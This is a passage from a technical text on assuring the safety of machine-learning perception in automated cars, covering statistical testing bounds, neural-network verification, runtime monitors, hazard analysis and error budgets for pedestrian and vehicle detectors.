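which equals G if h(x) is 1 for every error and is smaller otherwise. In the braking car, h is close to 0 for a pedestrian missed at 60 metres, and some metrics therefore count only the hazardous errors.

The formula still treats each image as a separate demand, so G is the same whether the misses are scattered or bunched into a few encounters. A team therefore has to decide what counts as one demand and one error before counting. For the braking car, it is sensible to treat each encounter as one demand, and to record an error whenever the detector loses a pedestrian within stopping range for 0.4 seconds or more.

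### How many error-free samples are enough

Suppose the true error probability is p, and the team tests n demands drawn independently from the operational profile. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is ε or more, this chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim that p is below ε with confidence 1 − δ, the team needs that chance to be no more than δ:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

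The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − ε) is negative. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 error-free samples.

At 95% confidence, the number of samples needed, n, is roughly 3/ε, where ε is the claimed error rate, so a claim of one error in a million takes about three million samples. Raising the confidence adds far fewer samples. At ε = 0.001, going from 95% to 99.99% increases n from about 3,000 to 9,206.

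A good detector can fail this test. One with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 samples. A team can plan for this by allowing some errors from the start. If it allows one, it needs about 4,740 samples to make the same claim. The team cannot wait until it sees an error to allow one, because the stated confidence would then be wrong.

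For larger numbers of errors, the same reasoning applies with the binomial distribution. Kläs and colleagues work through an example in which a model decides whether an image contains a stop sign. The target is a miss probability of at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. To meet it in a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the model must miss fewer than 149, which is an observed miss rate below 0.15%.

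### What the data must satisfy

The formula is only as good as its assumptions about the samples, and driving data easily violates them.

Consecutive video frames are far from independent. At ten frames a second, 2,995 frames take about five minutes to record. If they come from encounters of 30 frames each, and the detector either finds or misses the pedestrian throughout an encounter, the team has only about 100 independent samples. An error-free result then supports a bound of about 3% rather than 0.1%. Even separate encounters may be dependent if they all happened on the same street on the same evening.

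The samples must also represent the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Zhao and colleagues, points out that teams normally collect balanced training data so that the model does well on every category of input. A test set drawn from this data has the same balance, which may be very different from actual use. A team can correct for this by estimating the error rate separately for each condition and weighting the results to match actual use, but it then needs enough samples in every condition.

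A well-drawn sample can also go out of date. Suppose a tenth of 2,995 error-free encounters took place at dusk. Those 300 encounters, taken alone, show only that the dusk error rate is below 1%. If half of all encounters happen at dusk in winter, the team can no longer rely on the overall bound of 0.1%.

Kläs and colleagues add that the test data must be unseen and correctly labelled. If a team retrains the detector to fix a miss and then reruns the same images, an error-free result is weak evidence because the team has fitted the model to those images. Each retrained version needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

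Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every labelling fault hides a real miss. In the stop-sign example, a labelling fault rate of 0.1% reduces the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. For a target of ε = 0.001, the same fault rate would equal the entire permitted error rate, so no number of error-free samples would be enough to show that the target was met. Teams that aim for very low error rates may therefore benefit more from checking labels than from collecting more images.

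### Proving robustness

Sampling leaves the inputs between the samples untested. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but usually for a narrower property called local robustness. For a given image x and a small distance d, the tool tries to prove that

$$N(x') = N(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le d$$

This means that the classification stays the same even if every pixel changes by up to d, in any combination.

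Research groups compare their neural network verification tools in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe each problem as a network, a property and a time limit. The property file describes a counterexample, such as an image within the permitted distance that gets a different label. The tool has to find a counterexample or prove that none exists. It gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

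One family of methods uses a constraint solver on the whole problem. Many networks consist of linear steps and a simple function, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU neuron is therefore in one of two states, and once all the states are fixed, the network is a linear function that a solver can handle easily. If 50 neurons could be in either state, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of states. Solvers rule out many combinations at a time, but the work can still grow very quickly.

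Bounding methods instead calculate a range that must contain the output. For example, a toy network might have a single input x between 0.4 and 0.6 and two hidden neurons that each compute max(0, x). Its output is the first neuron minus the second plus 0.1, which always equals 0.1. Interval arithmetic keeps only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, which gives an output range of −0.1 to 0.3. This range is correct but too loose to prove that the output is positive. Linear bound propagation also tracks how each neuron depends on x, so the two terms cancel and the proof succeeds.

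Linear bounds also become loose when a neuron could be in either state. Tools then split the neuron into its two cases and bound each separately, a procedure called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which came first in both 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Given enough time, such methods can in principle always reach an answer for ReLU networks. The competition allows six hours for a whole set of problems, for example 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each.

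In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues put the limit of bounding methods at about 10,000 hidden neurons, far below the millions in networks used in practice. Entrants in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, now attempt much larger networks. Its 2025 and 2026 problem sets include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights in its standard form, and the 2026 sets also include a vision transformer. But *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists VGG-16 in the extended track, which is for problem sets that fewer than half of the teams voted to include in the main track. One tool in the 2025 competition, NNV, offers a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

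Network size is a poor guide to what a tool has proved. Bensalem and colleagues note that verification methods limit either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that may vary. A proof about a very large network may therefore cover changes to only a few pixels, or changes too small to see.

Even a completed proof may not fully apply to the software in the car, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. In earlier competitions, the judges accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by no more than a tiny tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly and treat outputs that miss it by up to 0.0001 as a separate category. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the boundary may still depend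 on the details of the computation.

### Robust but wrong

A classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust, because its answer never changes. Dong, Zhao and colleagues use this example to show why robustness alone is not evidence of reliability. They therefore use astuteness, a stricter property that requires the answers near a given image to be correct as well as constant. Checking astuteness requires a correct label, which people can supply only for images they have looked at.

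The proofs also cover very little of the operating domain. Suppose a tool has proved that the detector is astute around one image for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The image shows a pedestrian in a dark coat against a light wall. If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by perhaps 0.5. The new image is far outside the proven region, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Thousands of such proofs would still leave gaps between one frame and the next.

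Improving robustness can also make a model less accurate. Adversarial training trains a model on deliberately altered images. Dong, Zhao and colleagues applied it to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The classifier became more robust, but its error on ordinary test images rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. For a traffic-sign detector on a wheeled robot, mean average precision, a common accuracy score for detectors, fell from about 0.98 to 0.81. They warn that a loss this large may make the model less reliable overall.

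Robustness proofs are still useful for a narrower claim, such as that sensor noise of a stated size will not change the result on a set of important scenes. Deriving an error rate over the whole domain from these proofs also requires stating how much weight to give each small region and what happens in the unchecked regions.

### Adding up small regions

Dong, Zhao and colleagues propose a reliability model that does this. It divides the input space into m small cells and writes the error probability, which they call λ, as

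$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i \, \lambda_i$$

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the model's error rate within that cell. They demonstrate it on a synthetic problem in which the model has to classify points in a square with sides of length 1.

1. They measure the smallest distance between two points with different labels, which is 0.004013, and choose cells with sides of 0.004. Each cell should then contain only one correct label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
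2. They estimate the operational profile by placing a smooth bump of probability on each collected point and averaging the bumps. The value at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Op_i.
3. They draw random points in each cell, run the model on them, and take the share of wrong answers as λ_i. The collected points in a cell supply its correct label. If the cell has none, the majority vote of the model's own answers does. A cell that contains points with different labels gets an error rate of 1, to be safe.
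4. They multiply and add, and combine the uncertainties of the separate estimates into an upper bound for λ.

They repeated the exercise on two more sets of points, one sparse and one dense.

| Data | Cells | Error on separate test points | Average error per cell | Estimate of λ | Reported upper bound (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
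| Sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the first example, the weighted estimate is well above the plain average over cells because errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where most of the points also are.

The comparison with the test error is less reassuring. If the test points come from the operational profile, as the method assumes, their error rate is a direct estimate of λ. That rate is almost four times the model's estimate in the first example and nearly ten times in the sparse one. Dong, Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers are robust. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the treatment of cells without data is a more likely cause. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the vote among its own predictions yields the wrong label, and the cell adds no error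 to the estimate. The gap is smallest for the dense data, which fits this explanation. Dong, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the voting rule is a strong assumption where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions.

The upper bounds also look too tight. The stated formula sets the bound at the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of its variance. With the listed variance of 0.000004, the bound in the first example should be about 0.88%, not 0.490%. The printed figures match the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance itself. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the bounds are wrong.

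With real images, the method needs too many cells to be practical. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Even splitting each number's range in half would produce 2^196,608 cells, a figure with more than 59,000 digits. Dong, Zhao and colleagues faced this problem with a simulated underwater robot whose object detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage.

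Their workaround is to train another network that compresses each image to eight numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and turn the points back into images. They then measure the error rate in small regions around a random sample of k such images and take a weighted average. This makes the calculation possible, but the result covers only the neighbourhoods of images resembling those already collected. They also ignore the uncertainty in the profile and in each region's error rate, assuming that the choice of the k regions matters more. The reconstructed images keep the main features of the objects but blur the background, which could matter for a detector that confuses pedestrians with signposts.

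The safety argument built on this model covers only classification. Dong, Zhao and colleagues leave the robot's localisation, detection timing and object tracking to future work, so an engineer who wanted to bound long detection gaps in the braking car would first need a new measure. For now, sampling encounters directly is simpler and requires fewer assumptions. The cell model is more useful for showing where a detector is weak and how its error rate would change if the operational profile changed.

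### Boxes around past behaviour

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a network on its own can reach the reliability critical systems need, because its failures are too easy to find. They suggest pairing it with a runtime monitor that can reject doubtful outputs. Rejecting every output would make the component safe but useless, so the aim is to reject as few as possible while still guaranteeing safety.

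The proposed monitor uses boxes to summarise the network's past behaviour. The team runs the network on recorded inputs and records the neuron values in a late layer and whether the final answer was correct. It groups similar records and draws a box around each group, spanning the lowest to the highest value of each neuron. Boxes are positive if they surround correct answers and negative if they surround wrong ones. In operation, the monitor accepts an answer if the neuron values fall in a positive box for that answer and rejects it if they fall in a negative one. Values outside every box indicate an unfamiliar input.

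*Outside the Box* (2019) had already used such boxes to monitor networks, and *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) added a third verdict, "uncertain". A box can fit the records loosely. If two neurons always rise and fall together, the records lie along a diagonal, and the box around them includes two large empty corners. A monitor will accept inputs that fall in those corners, although they resemble nothing in the records. Drawing boxes around smaller groups of records reduces this problem.

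Bensalem and colleagues then ask for two statistical bounds. The first is that the network's error rate on inputs in each box b should be at most ε_b, with confidence 1 − δ_b. The error-free-sample formula can give this bound. For example, 2,995 error-free samples in a box give ε_b = 0.001 at 95% confidence. The second bound limits how often future inputs fall outside the known boxes. Bensalem and colleagues left combining the two bounds to future work, and no later paper seems to have derived the combined bound.

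A crude version is not hard to write down. Let η be an upper bound, with confidence 1 − δ_η, on the chance that an input falls outside all positive boxes. Then

$$P(\text{wrong answer or no accepted answer}) \le \max_b \varepsilon_b + \eta$$

with confidence at least 1 − δ_η − Σδ_b, because each bound can fail and the chances of failure add up at worst. The team has to draw the boxes first and estimate the bounds from fresh data. A box drawn around correct answers will naturally contain few errors among the records that shaped it.

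Bounding the error in each box separately takes many samples. With 100 boxes, ε_b = 0.001 and half of a total δ of 0.05 reserved for the boxes, each box needs 8,290 error-free samples, or 829,000 in all, and rare boxes may take years to fill. A single bound on all accepted inputs together, with the same share of δ, would need only 3,688. But the separate bounds remain valid under some changes in the operational profile. If dusk becomes more common, the share of inputs in each box may change, but the average error over the positive boxes still cannot exceed the largest ε_b. This holds only while the inputs within each box stay similar.

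Most later work has taken other approaches. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) uses boxes to screen questions to fine-tuned language models and enlarges the boxes until 95% of familiar questions pass. This sets the false alarm rate at 5% but gives no limit on how many unsuitable questions also pass. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) also aims to recognise unfamiliar inputs, not to bound the model's error. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) produces statistical bounds on perception error that vary with the state of the system, but it does not use boxes.

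Boxes can also make formal verification easier. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes proving a property of only the later layers of a network, for all neuron values inside a box. This is a much smaller problem because the tool does not have to analyse the image or the earlier layers. The guarantee applies only while the neuron values stay inside the box, which the monitor checks during operation.

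### How much credit a monitor earns

Kläs and colleagues had already combined test results with monitoring in a simpler way, without boxes. Let p be the upper bound on the model's miss rate within its operating domain, q the chance that the car is outside that domain, and m the lower bound on the share of misses that the monitor detects. Because nobody can test everything outside the domain, they assume that the model always fails there. Apart from a negligible term, their calculation amounts to

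$$P(\text{undetected miss}) \le p\,(1-q)\,(1-m) + q$$

In the stop-sign example, the target is again 0.2%. If experts put q at 0.05%, p may be at most 0.15%. If the monitor detects 85 of about 200 misses, we can be 99.99% confident that it detects at least 30% of all misses, and the permitted p rises to 0.21%. Adding a satellite-navigation check that detects about half of departures from the domain, such as crossing the border from Germany into France, raises it to 0.25%. Allowing for 0.1% labelling faults lowers it to 0.15%.

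Kläs and colleagues would not give the same credit to a general detector of unfamiliar inputs. A team can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm, but it cannot say how many unsuitable inputs the detector misses, because the team has no representative sample of everything outside the domain. They recommend such detectors as a last line of defence and leave them out of the calculation. The same objection applies to boxes that signal unfamiliar inputs.

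A good model also makes its monitor harder to test, because there are fewer misses to test it on. If the model had made 20 misses instead of 200, and the monitor had detected every one, the team could claim only that the detection rate was at least 63%, at the same confidence.

Finally, a detected miss counts as a success for the monitor only if the rest of the system responds safely to the warning. If a car treats rejected images as an empty road and the monitor rejects five in a row, the braking logic loses track of the pedestrian for half a second, just as it would if the detector had missed the pedestrian and the monitor had not noticed.

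## From system hazards to requirements on the component

Before a team can use a component analysis, it has to decide which errors to count and how many it can accept. The detector alone doesn't determine either, so engineers start with the whole car. They list the dangerous things the car could do, identify which detector outputs could make it do them, and give each of those outputs a share of the risk allowed for the whole car.

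Salay and colleagues describe an earlier study that started from the requirement that a car stop when a pedestrian is crossing, and derived a requirement that the car's pedestrian detector locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. They object that the study offers no general method for deriving component requirements from system requirements. The derived requirement also does not specify how often the detector may be wrong by more than 50 cm before the car becomes too dangerous.

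### Fault trees and control loops

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for dangerous conditions and their causes. The classic technique is the fault tree. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) traces it to Bell Laboratories and the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s. The analyst puts a hazard at the top, asks which events could cause it, joins them with AND and OR, and repeats this for each event until only basic events remain. In a small tree for the braking car, the car hits a pedestrian if the brakes fail, OR if the detector loses the pedestrian for too long AND the driver does not brake.

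The analyst then looks for the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the hazard. In this example, one set is a brake failure alone, and the other is a long detection gap together with a driver who fails to brake. If a long gap occurs in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the driver fails to brake in 1 in 10, the second set causes the hazard in 1 encounter in 10,000. As before, multiplying is valid only if the two events are independent.

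A fault tree is less useful for analysing accidents in which no component failed. Thomas (2018) gives the example of an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw in 1993. Its software used two signs that the aircraft was on the ground: a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid over a wet runway without spinning up. The wheel brakes were unavailable for 4 seconds and reverse thrust for 9. Two people died, although the software had done what its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

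Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly for accidents like this. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards to prevent, draws the system as a set of controllers with their commands and feedback, identifies unsafe commands, and works out how each could come about. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the braking car, they might lead to these entries:

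| Unsafe command | In the braking car | Detector output that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | No braking for a pedestrian ahead | Misses in many successive images |
| Given when unsafe | Hard braking on an empty road, with a lorry behind | A pedestrian who does not exist |
| Given too early or too late | Braking starts inside the stopping distance | A late first detection, or a jump in position that resets the track |
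| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Brakes release before the car has stopped | Loss of the pedestrian at close range |

The last column covers only the detector. An analyst would also look for causes elsewhere, including those that arise when every part works as designed. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), common causes involving human operators include missing or delayed feedback and a mistaken idea of how the system behaves. The braking function might switch itself off in heavy rain without the driver noticing. Improving the detector would not help with that, so the requirement has to apply to the dashboard display.

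Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the techniques in an experiment with 21 students, who analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found more software safety requirements with STPA than with fault trees, but took longer. Leveson and others had earlier compared STPA with the standard aerospace process on an aircraft wheel brake, and reported that STPA found hazards the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. This evidence comes from novices and from STPA's developer, but the results agree, and the Warsaw case makes them plausible.

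However, STPA does not give probabilities. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method, so it can show that a long detection gap is dangerous but not how many gaps to allow. A fault tree can include probabilities but is only as complete as its list of events. Using both seems sensible. Waymo (2020) reports doing so, and values STPA for finding hazards that arise from non-obvious interactions between components.

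### A first attempt at a budget

In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) start from the accident rate of human drivers, which is about one severe accident in 100,000 hours. They want an automated car to do 10 to 100 times better, which means at most one collision in 1 to 10 million hours.

A missed vehicle causes a collision only in situations where the miss matters, such as when the car is closing on slower traffic. The study therefore multiplies the rate of severe misses by the share of time spent in such situations, which it estimates at 19.9% from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. A target of one collision in a million hours then allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, or one in 200,000 hours. The academic laser-scanner detector tested in the study produced 12.1 per hour, more than two million times the allowed rate.

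That comparison is rough, because the 12.1 comes from 17 missed frames in 1.4 hours of recordings, and those frames came from only three separate misses. Oboril and colleagues treat every frame as a new situation, and they acknowledge that this ignores how long each gap lasts. A usable budget has to specify which sequences of errors matter.

### The Integration Safety Case for Perception

Salay and colleagues build their linking argument around such sequences. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), sits between the safety case for the whole car and the argument about the detector. Its top claim is that the probability of the car crashing because of a perception error is below a given limit, assuming everything else works as designed.

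They turn each hazard from the system-level analysis that perception could cause into a hazardous misperception pattern. The first part of a pattern is a driving scenario in which some behaviour by the car would lead to a crash, such as waiting to turn left with traffic approaching. The second part is the set of error sequences that would produce that behaviour in that scenario, such as missing the oncoming car in enough successive frames for the car to start the turn.

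No list of hazards is complete, so the template reserves part of the budget for unlisted ones. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this share on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6%.

For each listed pattern *i*, they split the crash probability into three factors:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le \gamma_{\text{res}} + \sum_i e_i \, m_i \, c_i$$

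Here γ_res is the residual, e_i is the exposure (how often the scenario occurs), m_i is the misperception rate (how often the error sequence occurs once the car is in the scenario), and c_i is the crash rate (how often the two together end in a crash). The sum is valid if the patterns don't overlap, and the template describes how to redefine them if they do. Setting c_i to 1 is always safe, because it assumes every such sequence causes a crash. A further claim has to show that the pattern is complete, meaning that a car in the scenario can crash through misperception only if one of the listed sequences occurs.

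Only m_i depends directly on the detector, but it may be too small to measure. Salay and colleagues therefore break it down by perception conditions, such as rain or unusual paintwork, which make errors more likely without changing how the car drives. The misperception rate is the average of the rates under each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs in the scenario. *CODEI* (2025), a method for designing perception and decision-making together, similarly breaks down miss and false-alarm rates by distance, object size and light.

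The last step goes from sequences to single frames, because a detector processes one frame at a time. For each pattern, the engineer names the single-frame error it consists of, measures how often that error occurs, and writes a formula that relates the rate of the error to the rate of the pattern. Salay and colleagues call this formula the linking expression. They suggest that position errors in successive frames may be independent in rain. If the cause is a reflective car body, the error will probably recur in every frame, so the formula has to be different.

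### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in detail, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The detector is PointPillars, which finds objects in laser-scanner data. The operating domain follows the KITTI data set, recorded in Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. The car drives at up to 40 km/h, processes ten frames a second, and brakes at 2.01 m/s² in normal use and 2.86 m/s² in an emergency.

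Physics and simulation show that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle. By then the car has slowed to about 29 km/h. If the car loses sight of the stopped vehicle and accelerates, it reaches about 34 km/h and needs almost all the remaining 15.5 metres to stop. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. The tracker keeps a vehicle in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The pattern covers any approach with 14 or more misses, consecutive or not, so it includes some harmless sequences.

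They set the crash rate to 1 and assume a stopped car at every intersection, one every 500 metres. Since the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, the exposure is 1.11/500, or 0.0022. The one perception condition they separate out is a crowded scene, with more than ten objects within 40 metres. The longest approach lasts 55 frames, so if misses are independent and each has probability p, the linking expression is

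$$P(\text{14 or more misses}) \le \sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l} p^l (1-p)^{55-l}$$

| Scenes | Share of scenes (upper bound) | Frames tested | Car ahead missed | Upper bound on p | Bound on 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 4.3% | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting the last column by the share of scenes gives a misperception rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this rate by the exposure gives a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, excluding the residual.

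That small figure applies to each tenth of a second of driving. Over an hour it comes to about 0.008, or one crash in 126 hours. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and the study aims to demonstrate the method, not to show that this detector is safe enough.

Salay and colleagues note that crowded scenes dominate the result, although the detector missed cars slightly less often in them. Their upper bound is higher only because there were so few crowded frames, with three misses in 67. A team reading this budget should therefore collect more crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector. The bound may also be too low, because it relies on a normal approximation that works badly with three misses. An exact binomial calculation puts the upper bound for p near 15% instead of 11%, which raises the final result about sixteenfold.

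### How long errors last

The assumption that misses are independent affects the result even more. Salay and colleagues say that this assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every frame. If every missed car were missed in all frames, the misperception rate would equal the single-frame miss rate of about 7%, and the result would be 700 times higher.

An invented budget shows what this does to a requirement. Suppose a hazard may cause a crash with probability 10⁻⁸, the scenario has an exposure of 10⁻³, and the crash rate is 1. The misperception rate may then be at most

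$$\frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-3} \times 1} = 10^{-5}$$

Suppose also that the hazard requires five consecutive missed detections at a particular point in the approach. If misses are independent, their joint probability is p⁵, and the detector can be allowed to miss the object in one frame in ten, since 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. If misses are fully persistent, so that a detector that misses the first frame also misses the next four, the joint probability is p, and the detector can be allowed to miss the object in only one frame in 100,000.

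Real detectors presumably fall in between. If r is the chance that the detector misses a frame after missing the one before, the requirement becomes p × r⁴ ≤ 10⁻⁵.

| Dependence between misses | Highest permitted miss rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Independent (r = p) | 0.1 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.00016 |
| r = 0.9 | 0.000015 |
| Fully persistent (r = 1) | 0.00001 |

Even moderate persistence (r = 0.5) makes the requirement more than 600 times stricter than it is under independence. The hazard, the target and the car are the same in every row, so the assumption about dependence alone determines whether an ordinary detector passes easily or no available detector comes close to passing.

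The miss rate permitted in the independent case is also too high if five consecutive misses anywhere in a longer approach would be dangerous. A 30-frame approach has 26 places where a run of five could start, which lowers the permitted rate from 0.1 to about 0.053.

Counting dangerous gaps directly, one encounter at a time, would be safer because it needs no assumption about how misses within an encounter depend on each other, but it takes far more data. By the error-free-sample formula, a limit of 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 independent encounters without a dangerous gap, while a per-frame limit of 0.1 takes 29 frames without a miss. A team that relies on independence to justify the smaller sample needs evidence that misses are in fact independent. A reasonable check is to compare the lengths of gaps in recorded encounters with the lengths that independent misses would produce, separately for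 each perception condition.

### Injecting errors into a simulated car

Engineers can use physics to calculate which gaps are dangerous when the scenario is as simple as a stopped car. For more complicated traffic, they can inject errors into a simulation. They start with the perfect detector used in staged integration tests, which passes on the simulator's own list of objects. They then delete, move, delay or invent objects according to a set rule, and record when the car crashes.

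Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In the first scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light, and the team varied how often and for how long that vehicle disappeared from the list. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps had a much greater effect. The car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate, as long as each gap was short.

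The result was different for a jaywalking pedestrian. Apollo received her position in every frame, but the injected error sometimes made it treat her as a new object. As the probability of this error approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed, failed to predict her path and did not brake. The software in the Tempe crash had similarly lost a pedestrian's history. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry. The vehicle ahead is always in the car's path, so Apollo only needs to detect it now and then, but to brake in time for someone about to step into the path, it has to predict her movement.

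They also tried position errors in a test with a pedestrian standing in the road. The errors made little difference, because Apollo failed this test even when it received the exact position. A tighter requirement on the detector would not have helped, since the fault was in the planning.

A larger experiment suggests that the tolerance depends on which object the car misses, and when. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with injected errors. The car used a simple controller that waits for a gap in the cross traffic. Without injected errors, the car crashed in about 1 in 100 crossings.

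Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a crash by about 5.2, and phantom vehicles by 2.2. Persistent errors multiplied them by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for intermittent ones. Rotating the perceived positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. Errors about the third car in the cross traffic cut the odds by about three quarters. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular layout and traffic, so a team could not use the figures for another intersection.

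Whether the car "tolerates" an error also depends on what the team measures. When the probability of an injected error was 1% or 5%, the odds of a crash did not change significantly, but the average smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 to about 7 metres. The crash result is also imprecise, because at 5% the data are compatible with anything from a 36% reduction in the odds to a 53% increase. An experiment of this size can show which errors are very dangerous, but it is too small to establish that an error is harmless with the precision that a budget of 10⁻⁵ requires.

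Injecting errors takes much less effort than simulating realistic camera images. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes earlier work arguing that, for an emergency braking system, photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the injected errors have the right distribution. That condition is hard to meet because the injected errors have to match the real detector's in both duration and frequency, which the team can learn only from the detector's output.

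### Metrics that count only dangerous errors

Once a team knows which errors matter, it can score the detector on those alone. The case study needs only one measurement of PointPillars, the share of frames in which it misses the car directly ahead. Salay and colleagues call this a risk-aware metric. Missing a cyclist on the pavement or reporting a parked car as a van doesn't affect it. Each metric belongs to one scenario and one perception condition, so an engineer can trace it to a particular share of the budget.

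Standard accuracy scores combine all these errors. Mean average precision, for example, counts a reported box as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least a threshold the team chooses, often 70% for a car. Piazzoni and colleagues object that such scores do not account for how long errors last or which objects matter to the driving decision. A box slightly out of place may fail the overlap test and still lead the car to brake correctly.

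Oboril and colleagues judge perception errors by their effect on the driving decision. They use a published set of rules that gives the minimum safe distance to the vehicle ahead. They count an error only if the true distance is below this minimum and the perceived distance is above it, so that the planner treats a dangerous situation as safe. If the minimum is 30 metres, reporting a car at 32 metres when it is at 28 counts, but reporting it at 80 metres when it is at 60 does not, although the second error is five times as large.

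Even a better single-frame metric gives scattered misses and long gaps the same score, so only the linking expression can distinguish them. Some researchers therefore write requirements over sequences of frames from the start. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a formal logic in which engineers can state how detections must behave over time and space, then automatically check recordings against those requirements.

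Risk-aware metrics can also make a detector look better than it is if the team has misjudged which errors are dangerous. Average accuracy still counts errors the team thought unimportant, so it is worth keeping as a secondary check, particularly for comparing versions of the same detector.

### Where a budget can fail

Since the budget starts from a list of hazards, a missing hazard gets no requirement. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares standard STPA with an extended version that also covers how developers train the model, and reports that the standard method found only some of the hazards. The extension's developers made this comparison themselves, and it cannot reveal hazards that both versions miss. But it does show that a careful analysis with a respected method can miss hazards.

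The residual is supposed to cover these gaps, but the 0.6% suggested by Salay and colleagues is a weak basis for setting it. The figure describes crashes by human drivers, and they say that using it assumes the same figures apply to automated cars. But human drivers rarely forget a pedestrian's path because they have changed their minds about what they are seeing. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, which a team would have to convert into a probability before adding it to the budget. Whole-system tests are a better way to look for unlisted hazards, especially when the testers choose scenarios without consulting the hazard list.

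A pattern can also omit a dangerous sequence. In the jaywalking experiment, Apollo received a correct position in every frame and still failed to brake, so a pattern of missed detections would have contained no errors. The stopped-car study is similarly limited because it assumes that every detection gives the car's correct position and speed. The figure of 14 misses also excludes the time the tracker might need to recover. If the tracker needed several detections before accepting the vehicle again, those frames would prolong the interruption, and fewer than 14 misses could cause a crash.

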